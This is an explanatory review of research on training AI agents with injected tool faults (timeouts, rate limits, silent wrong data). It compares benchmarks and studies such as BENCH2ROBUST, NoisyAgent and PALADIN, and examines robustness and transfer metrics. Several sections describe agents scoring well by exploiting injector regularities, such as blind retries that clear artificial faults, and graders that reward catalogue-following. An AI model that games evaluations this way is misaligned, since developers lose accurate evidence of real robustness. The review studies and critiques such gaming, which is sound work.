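# Measuring whether training on injected faults prepares AI agents for real failures

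## What injected faults are, and what it would mean for training on them to transfer

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Engineers have done this to hardware and operating systems for decades, and Netflix made it routine for live internet services under the name chaos engineering. Developers of AI agents now use it too. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to search, make bookings, edit files and query databases, and those tools sometimes fail. Some developers therefore train their agents in environments where a program makes the tools fail at chosen moments, hoping the agents will learn to handle real failures. It is hard to tell whether they do, because an agent can get much better at handling injected faults for reasons that have little to do with real failures.

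### An agent's loop, and where a fault enters

One task in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a test suite for agents under stress, is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300. The model first writes a structured request, or tool call, for a flight search. Ordinary program code runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the two flights, requests a hold on the cheaper one, reads the result, and requests a confirmation. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call. A program then checks the reservation records, not the reply, and counts the task as a success only if Bob has a confirmed seat on the 300 flight.

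*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, where each $o$ is something it read and each $a$ is a tool call it made, and it draws its next call from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. The agent can observe the server only through this history, so it sees a crash, an expired password or a corrupted cache only as text or missing text.

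So an injector only has to sit between the agent and the tool and change what comes back. Gupta's version wraps every tool call in a short procedure:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Use it to pick a fault from a profile, which is a list of faults with probabilities. Most draws pick none.
3. If there is no fault, run the tool and return its true result.
4. If the fault is one that a retry can clear, return an error message without running the tool.
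5. Otherwise run the tool and return an altered version of its result.

Under the medium profile, each call has a 17.5% chance of failing. Timeouts and temporary rate limits (a server's refusal to take more requests for now) each account for a quarter of the faults, truncated results for a fifth, and changed data formats and stale data for the rest. In Bob's case, the search might return a "too many requests" error or an old price list on which the wrong flight is cheapest. Longer tasks tend to have more faults because they make more calls. If faults occur independently, a task with two calls has about a 32% chance of at least one fault, and a task with five calls has about a 62% chance.

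Because of step 4, no booking exists after an injected timeout on the booking call, so calling again is always safe. A real timeout can arrive after the server has already made the booking, and then a second call books Bob twice. An agent trained on this injector would have had no chance to learn the difference. An *injector regularity* is a pattern like this, which comes from the injecting program and has no counterpart in real failures. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because agents can exploit such patterns.

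Other injectors give up randomness for control. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record a clean run, then replay its tool responses with exactly one changed, so that the point where the two runs diverge can be traced to that change. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, log every fault that fires, which let them identify the 12.2% of fault-condition runs in which no fault reached the agent, in some cases because the agent had made no tool call. Excluding those runs raised the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

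### Kinds of fault

A *fault instance* is a single occurrence, such as the second search in Bob's task returning a particular error with particular wording. The *fault type* is the class it belongs to, such as "rate limit", regardless of the task, call or wording. A *fault family* is a group of types that share a cause or call for the same response, and researchers have to choose which of the two to group by. Mazumder and Lia put timeouts and refused permissions in one family because both arise before any data comes back. Grouping by response would separate them, since waiting often helps with a timeout but not with a missing permission. The choice of grouping matters when a study claims to have kept a whole family out of training.

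An *explicit fault* returns an error, while a *silent fault* returns something plausible but wrong. In one airline scenario from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the tool reports that it has changed a reservation when the stored reservation is unchanged. Empty results are harder to classify. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) counts a null return without any warning as an implicit failure, since the agent has to infer the problem from missing content. In tests of six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, compared with 26.8% when nothing was wrong.

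A *transient fault* disappears on retry and a *persistent fault* does not. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines this distinction with the explicit/silent one to get four kinds of fault. Iannillo and colleagues add intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. Classifying faults by persistence as well is useful because it determines the right response. An agent should retry after a transient fault. After a persistent one, it should try another tool or route if there is one, and otherwise stop and tell the user. An agent usually cannot tell from a single response whether a fault is persistent, because a "service unavailable" error may clear in two seconds or not until next week.

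Taken literally, Gupta's procedure ties the two distinctions together, because a retry can clear the faults that produce error messages but not the faults that alter results. An agent trained inside it could learn to retry after every error message, since it would never see one that retrying couldn't clear.

### Two distributions, one of them mostly unseen

Every fault an agent meets in training comes from a distribution over the fault's type, wording, persistence, and position in the task, and over the task itself. Faults in production come from a different distribution over the same variables, which nobody knows in full. If the two distributions were identical, testing the agent on new faults from the injector would be enough to show whether training had prepared it for real failures.

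The best attempt to estimate the true mix of faults comes from Iannillo and colleagues, who sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories of tool servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Among the failures they could classify, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. But people rarely report a timeout that clears on the second try, and the researchers say that such reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. They therefore use the mix as a stress test and make no claim about how often tools fail in operation. Gupta's medium profile, by contrast, gives at least half its weight to faults that clear on retry. The true mix in any one company's deployment could be near either, and it changes whenever someone updates a server.

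Zhou and colleagues describe the mismatch as a sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics for the difference between a simulator and the physical world. Roboticists address it with domain randomization, which varies the simulator so widely during training that reality is less likely to fall outside the range. This helps only with the conditions the developer thought to vary. In Zhou and colleagues' own test harness, runtime errors always strike the first tool call, and a model that calls the correct tool again gets full credit, even after an authorization error that would normally recur in production. They fix the position so that every model meets the error at the same step, which is sensible in a test. Training with the same setup would reward a model for simply retrying its first tool call after any error.

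Earlier research on image classifiers gives reason for caution about transfer. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, where random pixels turn black or white. It performed at chance level on images with uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. A network trained on uniform noise itself did better than people on such images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic distortions often carried over little or not at all to naturally occurring changes in the images. Language-model agents have an advantage over those networks because the text they were first trained on already includes a great deal about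 faults such as rate limits. This is a reason to expect more transfer, but it doesn't establish how much more.

### The robustness gap and the transfer ratio

The *robustness gap* is the success rate without faults minus the success rate with faults, for the same agent on the same tasks:

$$G = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{fault}}$$

The *transfer ratio* compares two agents that had equal amounts of training. One trained on a set of faults that included type $k$, the other on a set that left $k$ out. Both gains are relative to a third agent with the same amount of training and no injected faults, so that extra practice at the tasks does not count as robustness:

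$$T_k = \frac{\text{gain on } k \text{ when training left } k \text{ out}}{\text{gain on } k \text{ when training included } k}$$

A ratio of 1 means the agent did as well on the unfamiliar type as if it had trained on it, and 0 means nothing carried over. The figures below are invented success rates on the flight-booking tasks, with rate limits as type $k$.

| Agent (invented figures) | No faults | Rate limits | Gap |
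|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained without faults | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B: trained on faults including rate limits | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| C: trained on other faults only | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| D: trained on other faults only, by a harsher recipe | 66% | 52% | 14 points |

Agent C gained 12 points on rate limits and agent B gained 20, so the transfer ratio for C's training is 12/20, or 0.6.

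An agent can have a smaller gap and still perform worse. Agent D's gap is less than half of A's and also smaller than C's, yet D succeeds less often than C both with and without faults. D's gap is smaller than A's mostly because D does worse without faults. An agent can also become more useful without narrowing its gap, for example by improving ten points both with and without faults. Dividing the scores instead of subtracting them does not solve the problem. Iannillo and colleagues report a resilience ratio, the score with faults divided by the score without, and D (0.79) still ranks above C (0.78).

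Taori and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing two image models. One scored 0.80 on standard images and 0.75 on shifted ones, and the other scored 0.90 and 0.76. The first loses less accuracy under the shift, but the second is more accurate on both sets of images. They proposed that a useful intervention should raise two measures. *Relative robustness* is how much the intervention changes accuracy on shifted images. *Effective robustness* is accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from the model's standard accuracy, using a curve fitted to 78 ordinary models. Measuring effective robustness in agents would require scores from many ordinary agents on the same faulted tasks. Without those, a study should at least report its agent's scores with and without faults, both before and after training.

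The transfer ratio is unreliable when its denominator, the gain from training on rate limits directly, is small. On 200 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so if that gain is only two or three points, the ratio is mostly noise. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a similar measure for image classifiers. It divided a classifier's accuracy on a distortion absent from its training by the accuracy that direct training on that distortion achieves, then multiplied by 100. Because this measure divides accuracies rather than gains, a classifier with no special training already scored 14.0 on average. The paper also tested the effect of training harder on one attack, a small change spread over every pixel. Increasing the attack's strength in training from 4 to 32 raised the score on that attack from 72.1 to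 88.1 but lowered the average on six unfamiliar attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

### What a gain can consist of

Suppose an agent has trained on injected rate limits and now finishes more of the tasks that contain them. It may have memorised the error's wording and what earned reward after it. It may have acquired a fixed reaction, such as calling again after any error. Or it may have learned to diagnose, that is, to work out from the history what has gone wrong and pick a response that fits. All three raise the score on the training faults. They come apart on faults the agent has not met:

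| Unfamiliar fault | Remembered wording | Fixed reaction (retry) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type, new wording | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain |
| New explicit type, transient | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain |
| New explicit type, persistent | Little or no gain | No gain, and wasted calls | Gain: the agent changes route or stops |
| Silent fault | No gain | No gain, since no error sets off the retry | Gain, where the agent can check the result |

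Retrying deserves the most suspicion because it can greatly raise success on injected faults without any learning. Mazumder and Lia added a wrapper that repeated failed calls to their weakest agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Success rose from 3 cases in 10 to all 10 on both timeouts and refused permissions, but fell from 4 to 3 on stale data. The gain on refused permissions probably arose because the injector alters only one call, so the second attempt goes through, which a real refusal would seldom allow. Agents also tend to retry before any fault training. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), their next step after a first failed call was to retry the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and the rate was high for both strong and weak models.

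In the invented example, a retry habit could account for all of Agent C's transfer ratio of 0.6 if the "other faults" were timeouts and dropped connections. A high transfer ratio is evidence of diagnosis only when the fault type left out of training calls for a different response from the types included. A retry habit is still useful where most faults are transient, but how much it helps in production depends on the mix of faults there, which nobody has measured properly.

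An agent can diagnose a fault only from what it can see. In one of Mazumder and Lia's cases, the user wants India's current population and the injector substitutes the 2011 census figure. The response includes a year field, so an agent could discover the error. Two of five agents avoided it, and three presented the old figure as current. The benchmark by He and colleagues includes a fault only if the agent could, through normal tool calls, obtain evidence against the false value before relying on it. Without such evidence, a failure doesn't show whether the agent can diagnose faults.

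The evidence on which of these an agent has learned ranges from tests close to training to comparisons in real use. An *instance split* is the closest, and tests the agent on new instances of the fault types used in training. A *type split* tests it on fault types or families that the developers kept out of training, and behavioural tests measure what the agent does after a fault as well as how often it succeeds. Further from training, researchers compare injected faults with *production traces*, the recorded calls, results and messages of agents doing real work for users. An *incident replay* rebuilds the conditions of a documented failure and runs an agent in them. A comparison in real use is the furthest from training, because nobody chooses the faults.

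## Tests on new tasks with familiar kinds of fault

The instance split is the most common test of fault training. Developers train an agent on some tasks with the injector switched on, then run it on other tasks with the same injector. An agent that had only memorised how to finish its training tasks would not improve on the new ones. The test can also rule out other explanations for an improvement, depending on the injector and how the developers chose the test tasks.

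### Retry, switch or stop

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon ran the most thorough test of this kind in *BENCH2ROBUST* (2026). Their tasks are customer-service conversations for a simulated shop, with a second language model playing the customer. One customer, for example, wants to change the address on an order, exchange an item in it, and cancel another order. Of the 1,339 tasks, 114 come from τ²-bench, a standard customer-service benchmark, and the rest come from an extension of it in which some customers are vague or change their minds. The researchers trained on 937 tasks and tested on the other 402.

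For each tool call, the injector has a 60% chance of returning the true result and otherwise returns one of nine types of fault. The explicit faults (26%) are timeouts, rate limits, server errors, garbled responses, refused credentials, and schema drift, which is an error about a missing or unknown field. The silent faults (14%) are missing values, out-of-date statuses, and numbers shifted by 10–25%. An agent that makes ten calls has less than a 1% chance of avoiding every fault. The researchers call this a severe stress test and don't claim that it matches real failure rates. The injector adds at most five random faults to a conversation, and at most two in a row on the same tool.

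Random faults alone make it hard to judge an agent's choices, because a blind retry can succeed by luck and a sensible one can hit another random fault. The researchers therefore also fix what success requires in each conversation. In the retry scenario, every tool stays usable apart from the random faults. In the switch scenario, the injector blocks one tool for the whole conversation but leaves another that can supply the same information, such as a product search by name in place of a lookup by ID. In the stop scenario, the injector blocks every route to a solution, and the agent should hand the customer over to a human.

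The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task sixteen times, eight of them with faults, and training made the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A completed task earned up to 1 point, with deductions for long conversations, and an incomplete task earned at most 0.3. Making the same call three times halved the reward, and making it a fourth time reduced it to zero. Stopping correctly earned nothing, because the benchmark's scoring gives no credit for a task that nobody could complete. The test leaves out the stop scenario for the same reason. The rate of hand-overs rose from 23.7% to 33.3% during training, but the researchers don't treat this as evidence that the agent learned when to stop.

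Success rates on the 402 new tasks were as follows. "Memory" is a block of advice added to the agent's instructions.

| Agent | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Original model with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the original tools, training alone raised success under faults by 6.3 points and narrowed the robustness gap by about a seventh, from 44.2 points to 38.1. These scores had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.4 points across five evaluation runs, so the gain is unlikely to be evaluation noise. But the researchers trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, gained 4.1 points, from 33.3% to 37.4%.

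Success without faults hardly changed, which suggests that the gain didn't come merely from practice at shop tasks. The extension of τ²-bench has 473 ordinary tasks and 473 with vague customers, and the matching counts suggest that many of the vague tasks are rewrites of the ordinary ones. The researchers describe no step to keep such pairs on the same side of the split between training and test tasks, so the agent could have seen near-copies of test tasks in training. But if it had remembered their answers, it should also have done better without faults.

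A proper control would be an agent with the same amount of training but no faults. The closest run in the study used standard reinforcement learning. Its success rate under faults was 23.0% on all 1,339 tasks, compared with 23.2% for the original model. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether that run included injected faults. If it didn't, it is the control that the main result needs. If it did, exposure to faults didn't improve success without the rest of their method, which put the memory in the agent's instructions during training so that it would attempt more recoveries.

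### A larger gain from a running memory

The memory has a far bigger effect than training. It raised the original model's success rate by 16.8 points, from 20.1% to 36.9%. For each tool and error type, the memory estimates how often a conversation still succeeds after that error. It also lists which tools can replace which others and includes rules, such as retrying a failed tool at least once before doing anything else.

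The estimates start from the training tasks. If conversations recovered $\alpha$ times and failed $\beta$ times after a timeout on the order lookup, with a small starting value included in each count, the memory lists the chance of recovery as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. During the test, a program adds each task's benchmark result to these counts, and the agent reads the updated estimates on the next task. By the last of the 402 tasks, the estimates include results from the 401 earlier test tasks. The 16.8 points therefore don't measure transfer without exposure to test results. A deployed agent could get the same help only if it received a success or failure result after every job.

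A breakdown on all 1,339 tasks gives some idea of how much the updating matters. The original model succeeded in 23.2% of them. The rules and the list of substitutes raised this to 33.7%, then estimates from training raised it to 37.8%, and updating raised it to 41.6%. More than half of the improvement came from the rules and the list, which tell the agent what to do. These figures include the training tasks, and the researchers don't report how the memory without updating performed on the 402 new tasks.

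### Gains by fault type and severity

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also break down success by fault type, but every result for the trained agent in this breakdown includes the memory. The last column is therefore what training added to an agent that already had it. (A few differences are off by a tenth because of rounding.)

| Fault type | Original model | With memory | Trained, with memory | Added by training |
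|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% | +5.6 |
| Rate limit | 15.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% | +7.3 |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | +3.6 |
| Garbled response | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% | +1.0 |
| Refused credentials | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% | +10.2 |
| Schema drift | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% | +12.5 |
| Missing values | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% | +4.5 |
| Out-of-date status | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% | +5.4 |
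| Altered number | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% | +10.5 |

Training helped most with refused credentials, schema drift and altered numbers. These gains don't show that the agent learned to diagnose the harder faults, because a simple retry often clears them in this injector, though it shouldn't. Unless the scenario blocks a tool, every call is a fresh draw, so a refused credential clears on the next attempt with probability 0.60 and always by the third. A real refusal lasts until someone changes the credential. Similarly, a second call usually returns the true number after an altered one, so an agent can expose the error by repeating the call, whereas a real database with a wrong entry would return the same wrong number each time. The agent may have learned something better than retrying, but the table can't show it. The researchers treat the pattern as descriptive.

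The advantage of the trained agent with memory shrinks when fewer calls are faulty. As the share of clean calls rose from 60% to 95%, the original model's success rate rose from 21.6% to 53.2% and the trained agent's from 43.8% to 62.2%, so the difference fell from 22.2 points to 9.0. If training accounts for the same share of the difference as in the main test, it contributes less than 3 points when 95% of calls are clean, which would be hard to detect with 402 tasks.

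The advantage also varied with the caps on faults. It was 28.3 points when a tool could fail only once in a row and 19.9 when it could fail up to three times in a row. This drop would make sense if part of the advantage came from retrying, which helps most when the second attempt always works. But the researchers also raised the cap on total faults from three to seven, so either change could explain the drop. All of these severity results come from a single evaluation run.

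### From the shop to other kinds of task

Since the fault types stay the same, the researchers can also measure how much of the gain remains as the tasks become less like those in training. They tested the agent they had trained on the shop, without any memory, on airline bookings, telecom support, and a multi-step part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a separate benchmark for tool use.

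| Test tasks | Original model | Trained on the shop | Gain | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (402 new tasks) | 20.1% | 26.4% | +6.3 | 14% |
| Airline (584) | 30.7% | 33.4% | +2.7 | 9% |
| BFCL (200) | 13.5% | 15.0% | +1.5 | 8% |
| Telecom (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | +0.9 | Gap too small |

The gain on BFCL is three extra tasks and the gain on telecom is one, and the researchers didn't repeat these runs. None of the three gains would be convincing alone. There was hardly anything to gain on telecom, because the original model solves only 21.1% of those tasks even without faults and loses just 1.8 points with them.

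The decline looks less steep in the last column, which is calculated from the study's scores. Faults lowered the original model's score by about 44 points on shop tasks, 30 on airline tasks and 18 on BFCL, so training had less to restore outside the shop. Even so, the agent seems to have lost a good part of its gain when only the tasks and tools changed. Some of what it learned was probably specific to the shop, such as which lookup can replace another.

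In tests of seven models on ten sets of tasks, faults lowered success in 69 of 70 combinations. Even Qwen3-235B, which is nearly sixty times the size of the 4B model the researchers trained, lost 15.8 points on the original τ²-bench shop tasks. They trained only the 4B and 8B models, so it is unknown whether training would help a model as large as Qwen3-235B as much.

### Matching noise in training and test

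*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that the Amazon study lacks. Its training method, NoisyAgent, adds tool failures and incomplete, misleading or redundant tool results. It also makes user requests ambiguous, inconsistent or padded with irrelevant detail. A language model writes these alterations, so their wording varies more than that of a stock error message.

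The method mixes attempts with and without noise at the same task, with noise in at most half. It then scores each attempt against others of its own kind, using

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is the attempt's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within its group. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy ones. With all eight in one group, every success scores +1. With separate groups, the noisy success scores about +1.73 and each clean one about +0.58, so training reinforces success under noise three times as strongly. A schedule makes the noise harder and more frequent whenever the robustness gap falls below 5 points.

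The test was *AgentNoiseBench*, which adds noise to tasks from τ²-bench and from VitaBench, a benchmark of deliveries, in-store services and travel. Across six kinds of task, Qwen3-8B trained with noise beat the same model trained by the same method without noise by 1.25 to 5.5 points. For Qwen3-32B the margin was 2 to 7 points. On the unaltered benchmarks the margins were smaller, at 0.5 to 3 points, so training with noise narrowed the gap as well as raising both scores. For delivery tasks, the researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

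| Training of Qwen3-8B | Noisy delivery tasks | Clean delivery tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |

The full method scored 9.75 points higher than the original model on noisy tasks. Training without noise accounted for 4.25 of those points, which leaves 5.5 for the noise itself. A study that compared its agent only with the original model would therefore have overstated the effect of noise by nearly a factor of two. Training with noise in every attempt did worse than training with none, on both clean and noisy tasks, so a study that used only that schedule could have concluded that training on faults does harm.

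The number of tool calls suggests that the agent learned to do more than retry. On noisy shop tasks, it made 11.4 calls per conversation, compared with 13.7 for the model trained without noise. A habit of retrying should have raised the agent's number. Chen, Cai and colleagues also looked at 23 noisy shop tasks that their agent completed and the original model didn't. In 78% of them, the original model gathered all the information it needed but failed to carry out the final action.

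How new was the noise in the test? Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, took their kinds of noise from logs of conversations between users and agents, choosing those that were both common and costly. They then had a language model write the noise and tuned its instructions to hurt a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The result is demanding even for large models. On τ²-bench tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% with tool noise and to 72% with user noise. The wording and severity therefore differ from NoisyAgent's training. The kinds of noise barely do:

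| Kind of noise in the test | Closest kind in training |
|---|---|
| Tool: execution failures | Failures |
| Tool: incomplete responses | Incomplete |
| Tool: erroneous outputs | Misleading, which covers incorrect information |
| Tool: misleading signals | Misleading |
| Tool: redundant information | Redundant |
| User: ambiguous instructions | Ambiguous |
| User: inconsistent instructions | Inconsistent |
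| User: redundant information | Redundant |
| User: topic drift | None by name, though "inconsistent" covers needs that change over time |
| User: boundary probing | "Out-of-scope", which appears only in an appendix |

All five kinds of tool noise have a counterpart in training. Eight of the twelve people who wrote the NoisyAgent paper also wrote the benchmark. Because the same group chose the kinds of noise for both, the test cannot show whether they overlooked any that matter.

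The test tasks may not have been new. In the main text, Chen, Cai and colleagues say they trained in artificial environments that they generated. But in an appendix they list the training tasks as coming from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks also used for the test, and they don't mention separating training tasks from test tasks. The reported shop scores are consistent with a test on all 114 τ²-bench shop tasks (for example, 44.74% of tasks solved at least once is 51 of 114). So if the appendix is right, every τ²-bench shop task used in training was also in the test. The main text and appendix also give different batch sizes, so they may describe different runs.

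This problem affects the comparison with noise-free training less than it affects the raw scores, since both agents would have seen the same tasks. It could still affect the comparison, because an agent that remembers which item a customer wants to return has less need for an accurate order record, and training with noise may reward relying on such memories. Until the researchers clear up the discrepancy, the 5.5-point difference is good evidence that training with noise helps with similar noise, but weaker evidence that it helps on new tasks.

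### New services with familiar errors

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim in *PALADIN* that their method keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on "unseen tool APIs". An API is the interface through which a program calls a service, so an unseen API means a service the agent has never used, such as a different weather provider. The errors it returns may still be familiar. Any web service can report a rate limit with the standard code 429, and an agent that has learned to wait after a 429 can do the same with a new service.

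PALADIN combines fine-tuning with a lookup of recovery examples. To make the training data, the researchers cut recorded tool-use sessions at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery. They fine-tuned four open models on more than 50,000 sessions, about 80% of which contained failures. When the trained agent meets an error, the lookup finds the closest match in a bank of 55 or more examples and supplies its recovery action. The injected failures in training, the bank and the main test set, PaladinEval, all follow the same seven-class taxonomy. PaladinEval has one failure per session and covers every class, so it is an instance split by design.

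Two other test sets could go further. ToolReflectEval, which other researchers built, has prompts from a different collection of tool tasks. The Generalization Set combines unused prompts with errors that are missing from the bank, which comes close to a type split. But an error missing from the bank can still belong to one of the seven classes, and Vuddanti and colleagues don't show that these errors fall outside all seven.

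The reported results are also hard to interpret. In the text, the researchers give twelve figures for errors the agent has never seen, and eleven of them match the PaladinEval figures to within rounding. The exception is Gemma's task success, which is 87.4% in the text and 78.38% in the results table, apparently because two digits were swapped. Two different test sets are unlikely to agree so closely, so the text seems to repeat the PaladinEval results.

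The 95.2% figure appears in the abstract and the list of contributions, but not in the main results table or the discussion of generalization. The abstract could be read as giving a recovery rate, while the list of contributions calls it a percentage of training performance. It may be a ratio between test sets, since recovery on ToolReflectEval is 92% to 98% of recovery on PaladinEval, depending on the model, but the researchers don't show how they calculated it. At most, the figure is evidence of transfer to new services, not to new types of fault.

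The study is more informative about the lookup. The table gives the share of failures each agent recovered from on PaladinEval. The second column shows results for an agent trained only on successful sessions.

| Model | Original | Trained without failures | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
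| AM-Thinking | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training on failures raised recovery well above training on successes alone for three of the four models. For Llama it made no difference, and PALADIN's whole advantage came from the lookup. Training on failures helped task completion less. Without the lookup, PALADIN completed about as many tasks as the agent trained on successes with Gemma (57.3% against 57.4%), fewer with Llama (42.7% against 47.3%), and more with the other two models.

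The lookup is also the part least likely to work on a new type of fault, because it always returns the nearest example, even when the match is poor. If a booking call timed out after the server had already made the booking, the nearest example would probably be an ordinary timeout, and the recommended response to that in the catalogue is to retry.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for training, simulated the tools in the test, and graded the results using guidelines that specify which recovery strategies are valid. An agent could score well by following the catalogue's advice even where that advice would fail with a real service.

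### What new tasks leave open

An instance split can rule out memorised tasks as the reason for a gain, and the Amazon study makes a good case that they don't explain its result. But an agent with one fixed response to each familiar error could do as well as one that diagnoses the fault, so the gain could still come from memorised fault types.

In the catalogue by Vuddanti and colleagues, the correct response to the error "403 Forbidden" is to end the task and report the missing permission, without retrying. In the injector by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, the same error clears within three attempts unless the scenario blocks the tool, and the memory includes advice to retry after any failure. Agents trained in these two ways could learn opposite reactions to the same message and each pass its own test, so neither result would help a developer decide which agent to connect to a real service.

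Developers could learn more from an instance split, without adding new fault types, by rewording the error messages for the test, making refused permissions last for the whole conversation, lifting the cap on consecutive faults, or letting some calls take effect before they time out. Each change removes a pattern that the agent might have learned from the injector, so a gain that survived all of them would be much better evidence of diagnosis. Adding tasks would not have the same effect, because the 402 shop tasks already give a fairly precise estimate of success on nine types of fault, and any claim about faults in general would still rest on a sample of nine types.

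## Tests on kinds of fault left out of training

A type split tests the agent on kinds of fault that the developers kept out of training. An agent can still pass by repeating a fixed response it learned from familiar faults, if that response also works on the new ones, so the value of the test depends on which faults the developers leave out. Few researchers have run this test on agents trained with faults. The clearest published example is by Zhou and colleagues, but its main result looks much weaker when compared with the model's performance before any training.

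### Choosing what to leave out

The simplest split leaves out a single type. A developer might train on server errors (HTTP codes in the 500s) and test on timeouts. The two have different names and messages, but in many injectors both clear when the agent calls again. Suppose that after an error the agent makes another call with probability $r$, that this call is correct with probability $c$, and that the fault has cleared by then with probability $q$. If a second call is the only way to finish the task, the success rate is

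$$S = r \times c \times q$$

Suppose training on server errors makes the agent more likely to call again after any error message, which raises $r$ by $\Delta r$. The gain on timeouts is $\Delta r \times c \times q$, and it would be the same if training had included timeouts, so the transfer ratio is 1. This looks like perfect transfer, although the agent has learned nothing about timeouts. If a permission stays refused, $q$ is 0 and the same habit gains nothing.

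Leaving out a whole family of faults helps only if the faults are grouped by the right response to them. If a developer leaves out all network errors but trains on temporary rate limits, the agent can still learn to retry from the rate limits. Leaving out every explicit error and training only on silent faults would mostly prevent this, but the developer would still have to decide which group borderline cases such as empty results belong to.

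The most demanding split leaves out every fault that calls for a particular response. A developer could use the retry, switch and stop scenarios of Chen, Nguyen and colleagues to train an agent on faults it can get past by retrying or switching tools, then test it on faults after which it should stop. A habit of retrying is harmful in those tests, so the agent may do worse than a control agent trained without faults, which would make the transfer ratio negative.

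If stopping is never rewarded in training under this split, the agent may lose the habit of stopping even when it has worked out that a tool is permanently gone. The developer could avoid this by leaving out only the faults that call for a stop and including other tasks where stopping is rewarded, such as those where a customer wants something the shop's rules forbid. Failure on the omitted faults would then point to poor diagnosis rather than a lack of practice at stopping.

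Intuition is a poor guide to how different two types are, as the image-noise experiments by Geirhos and colleagues showed. A developer could measure the difference by training a separate agent on each type of fault and testing it on all the others. If nearly all the gain carries over between two types, they would count as one type when the developer splits faults between training and testing.

### Distinct failures under one label

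A single label can also cover several different problems. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The agents made these mistakes on ordinary tasks, not in response to injected faults, but sorting faults into types presents the same difficulty. They sorted 961 of the failures both by cause and into eight fixed categories such as "incomplete".

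The "incomplete" category held 264 failures, which fell into 163 groups by cause. In one group, the agent planned a call but never issued it. In another, it kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file. The categories for violated instructions and failed verification contained 107 and 102 groups. A developer who left "incomplete" failures out of training would therefore be testing the agent on a mixture of problems, some of which training might already have covered under another label.

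Sorting failures by cause doesn't settle how many types there are. Huang and colleagues turned a description of each failure into a list of numbers, linked failures with similar lists, and used a language model to judge borderline pairs. They then split any group whose members were not clearly closer to each other than to outsiders. Without this splitting step, they got 23 groups, one of which contained 650 of the 961 failures. With it, they got 505 groups, and a stricter setting gave 665, of which only 38 had more than one member. In a check on failures kept out of the sorting, agreement was 91.8% for the finer version and 78.0% for the 23 groups. However, the largest of the 505 groups had just 11 failures, too few for a useful split by type. Developers therefore have to accept broader types than the causes would justify and report what they combined.

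*Sibling tests*, another part of the method, can be used to check a fault type before building a split around it. For each failure, the researchers proposed a condition that triggers the mistake, then built new tasks that kept the condition and changed the setting. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved its report, a sibling task might be a database query that must also end with a saved file. Of the 94 conditions they tested on at least three siblings, 48 never reproduced the mistake, and only 20 reproduced it in at least two thirds of the siblings. A plausible explanation of one failure was a weak guide to what the agent would do on other tasks. A label like "timeout" could also be a weak guide if an agent reacts quite differently to timeouts on a search and timeouts on a payment.

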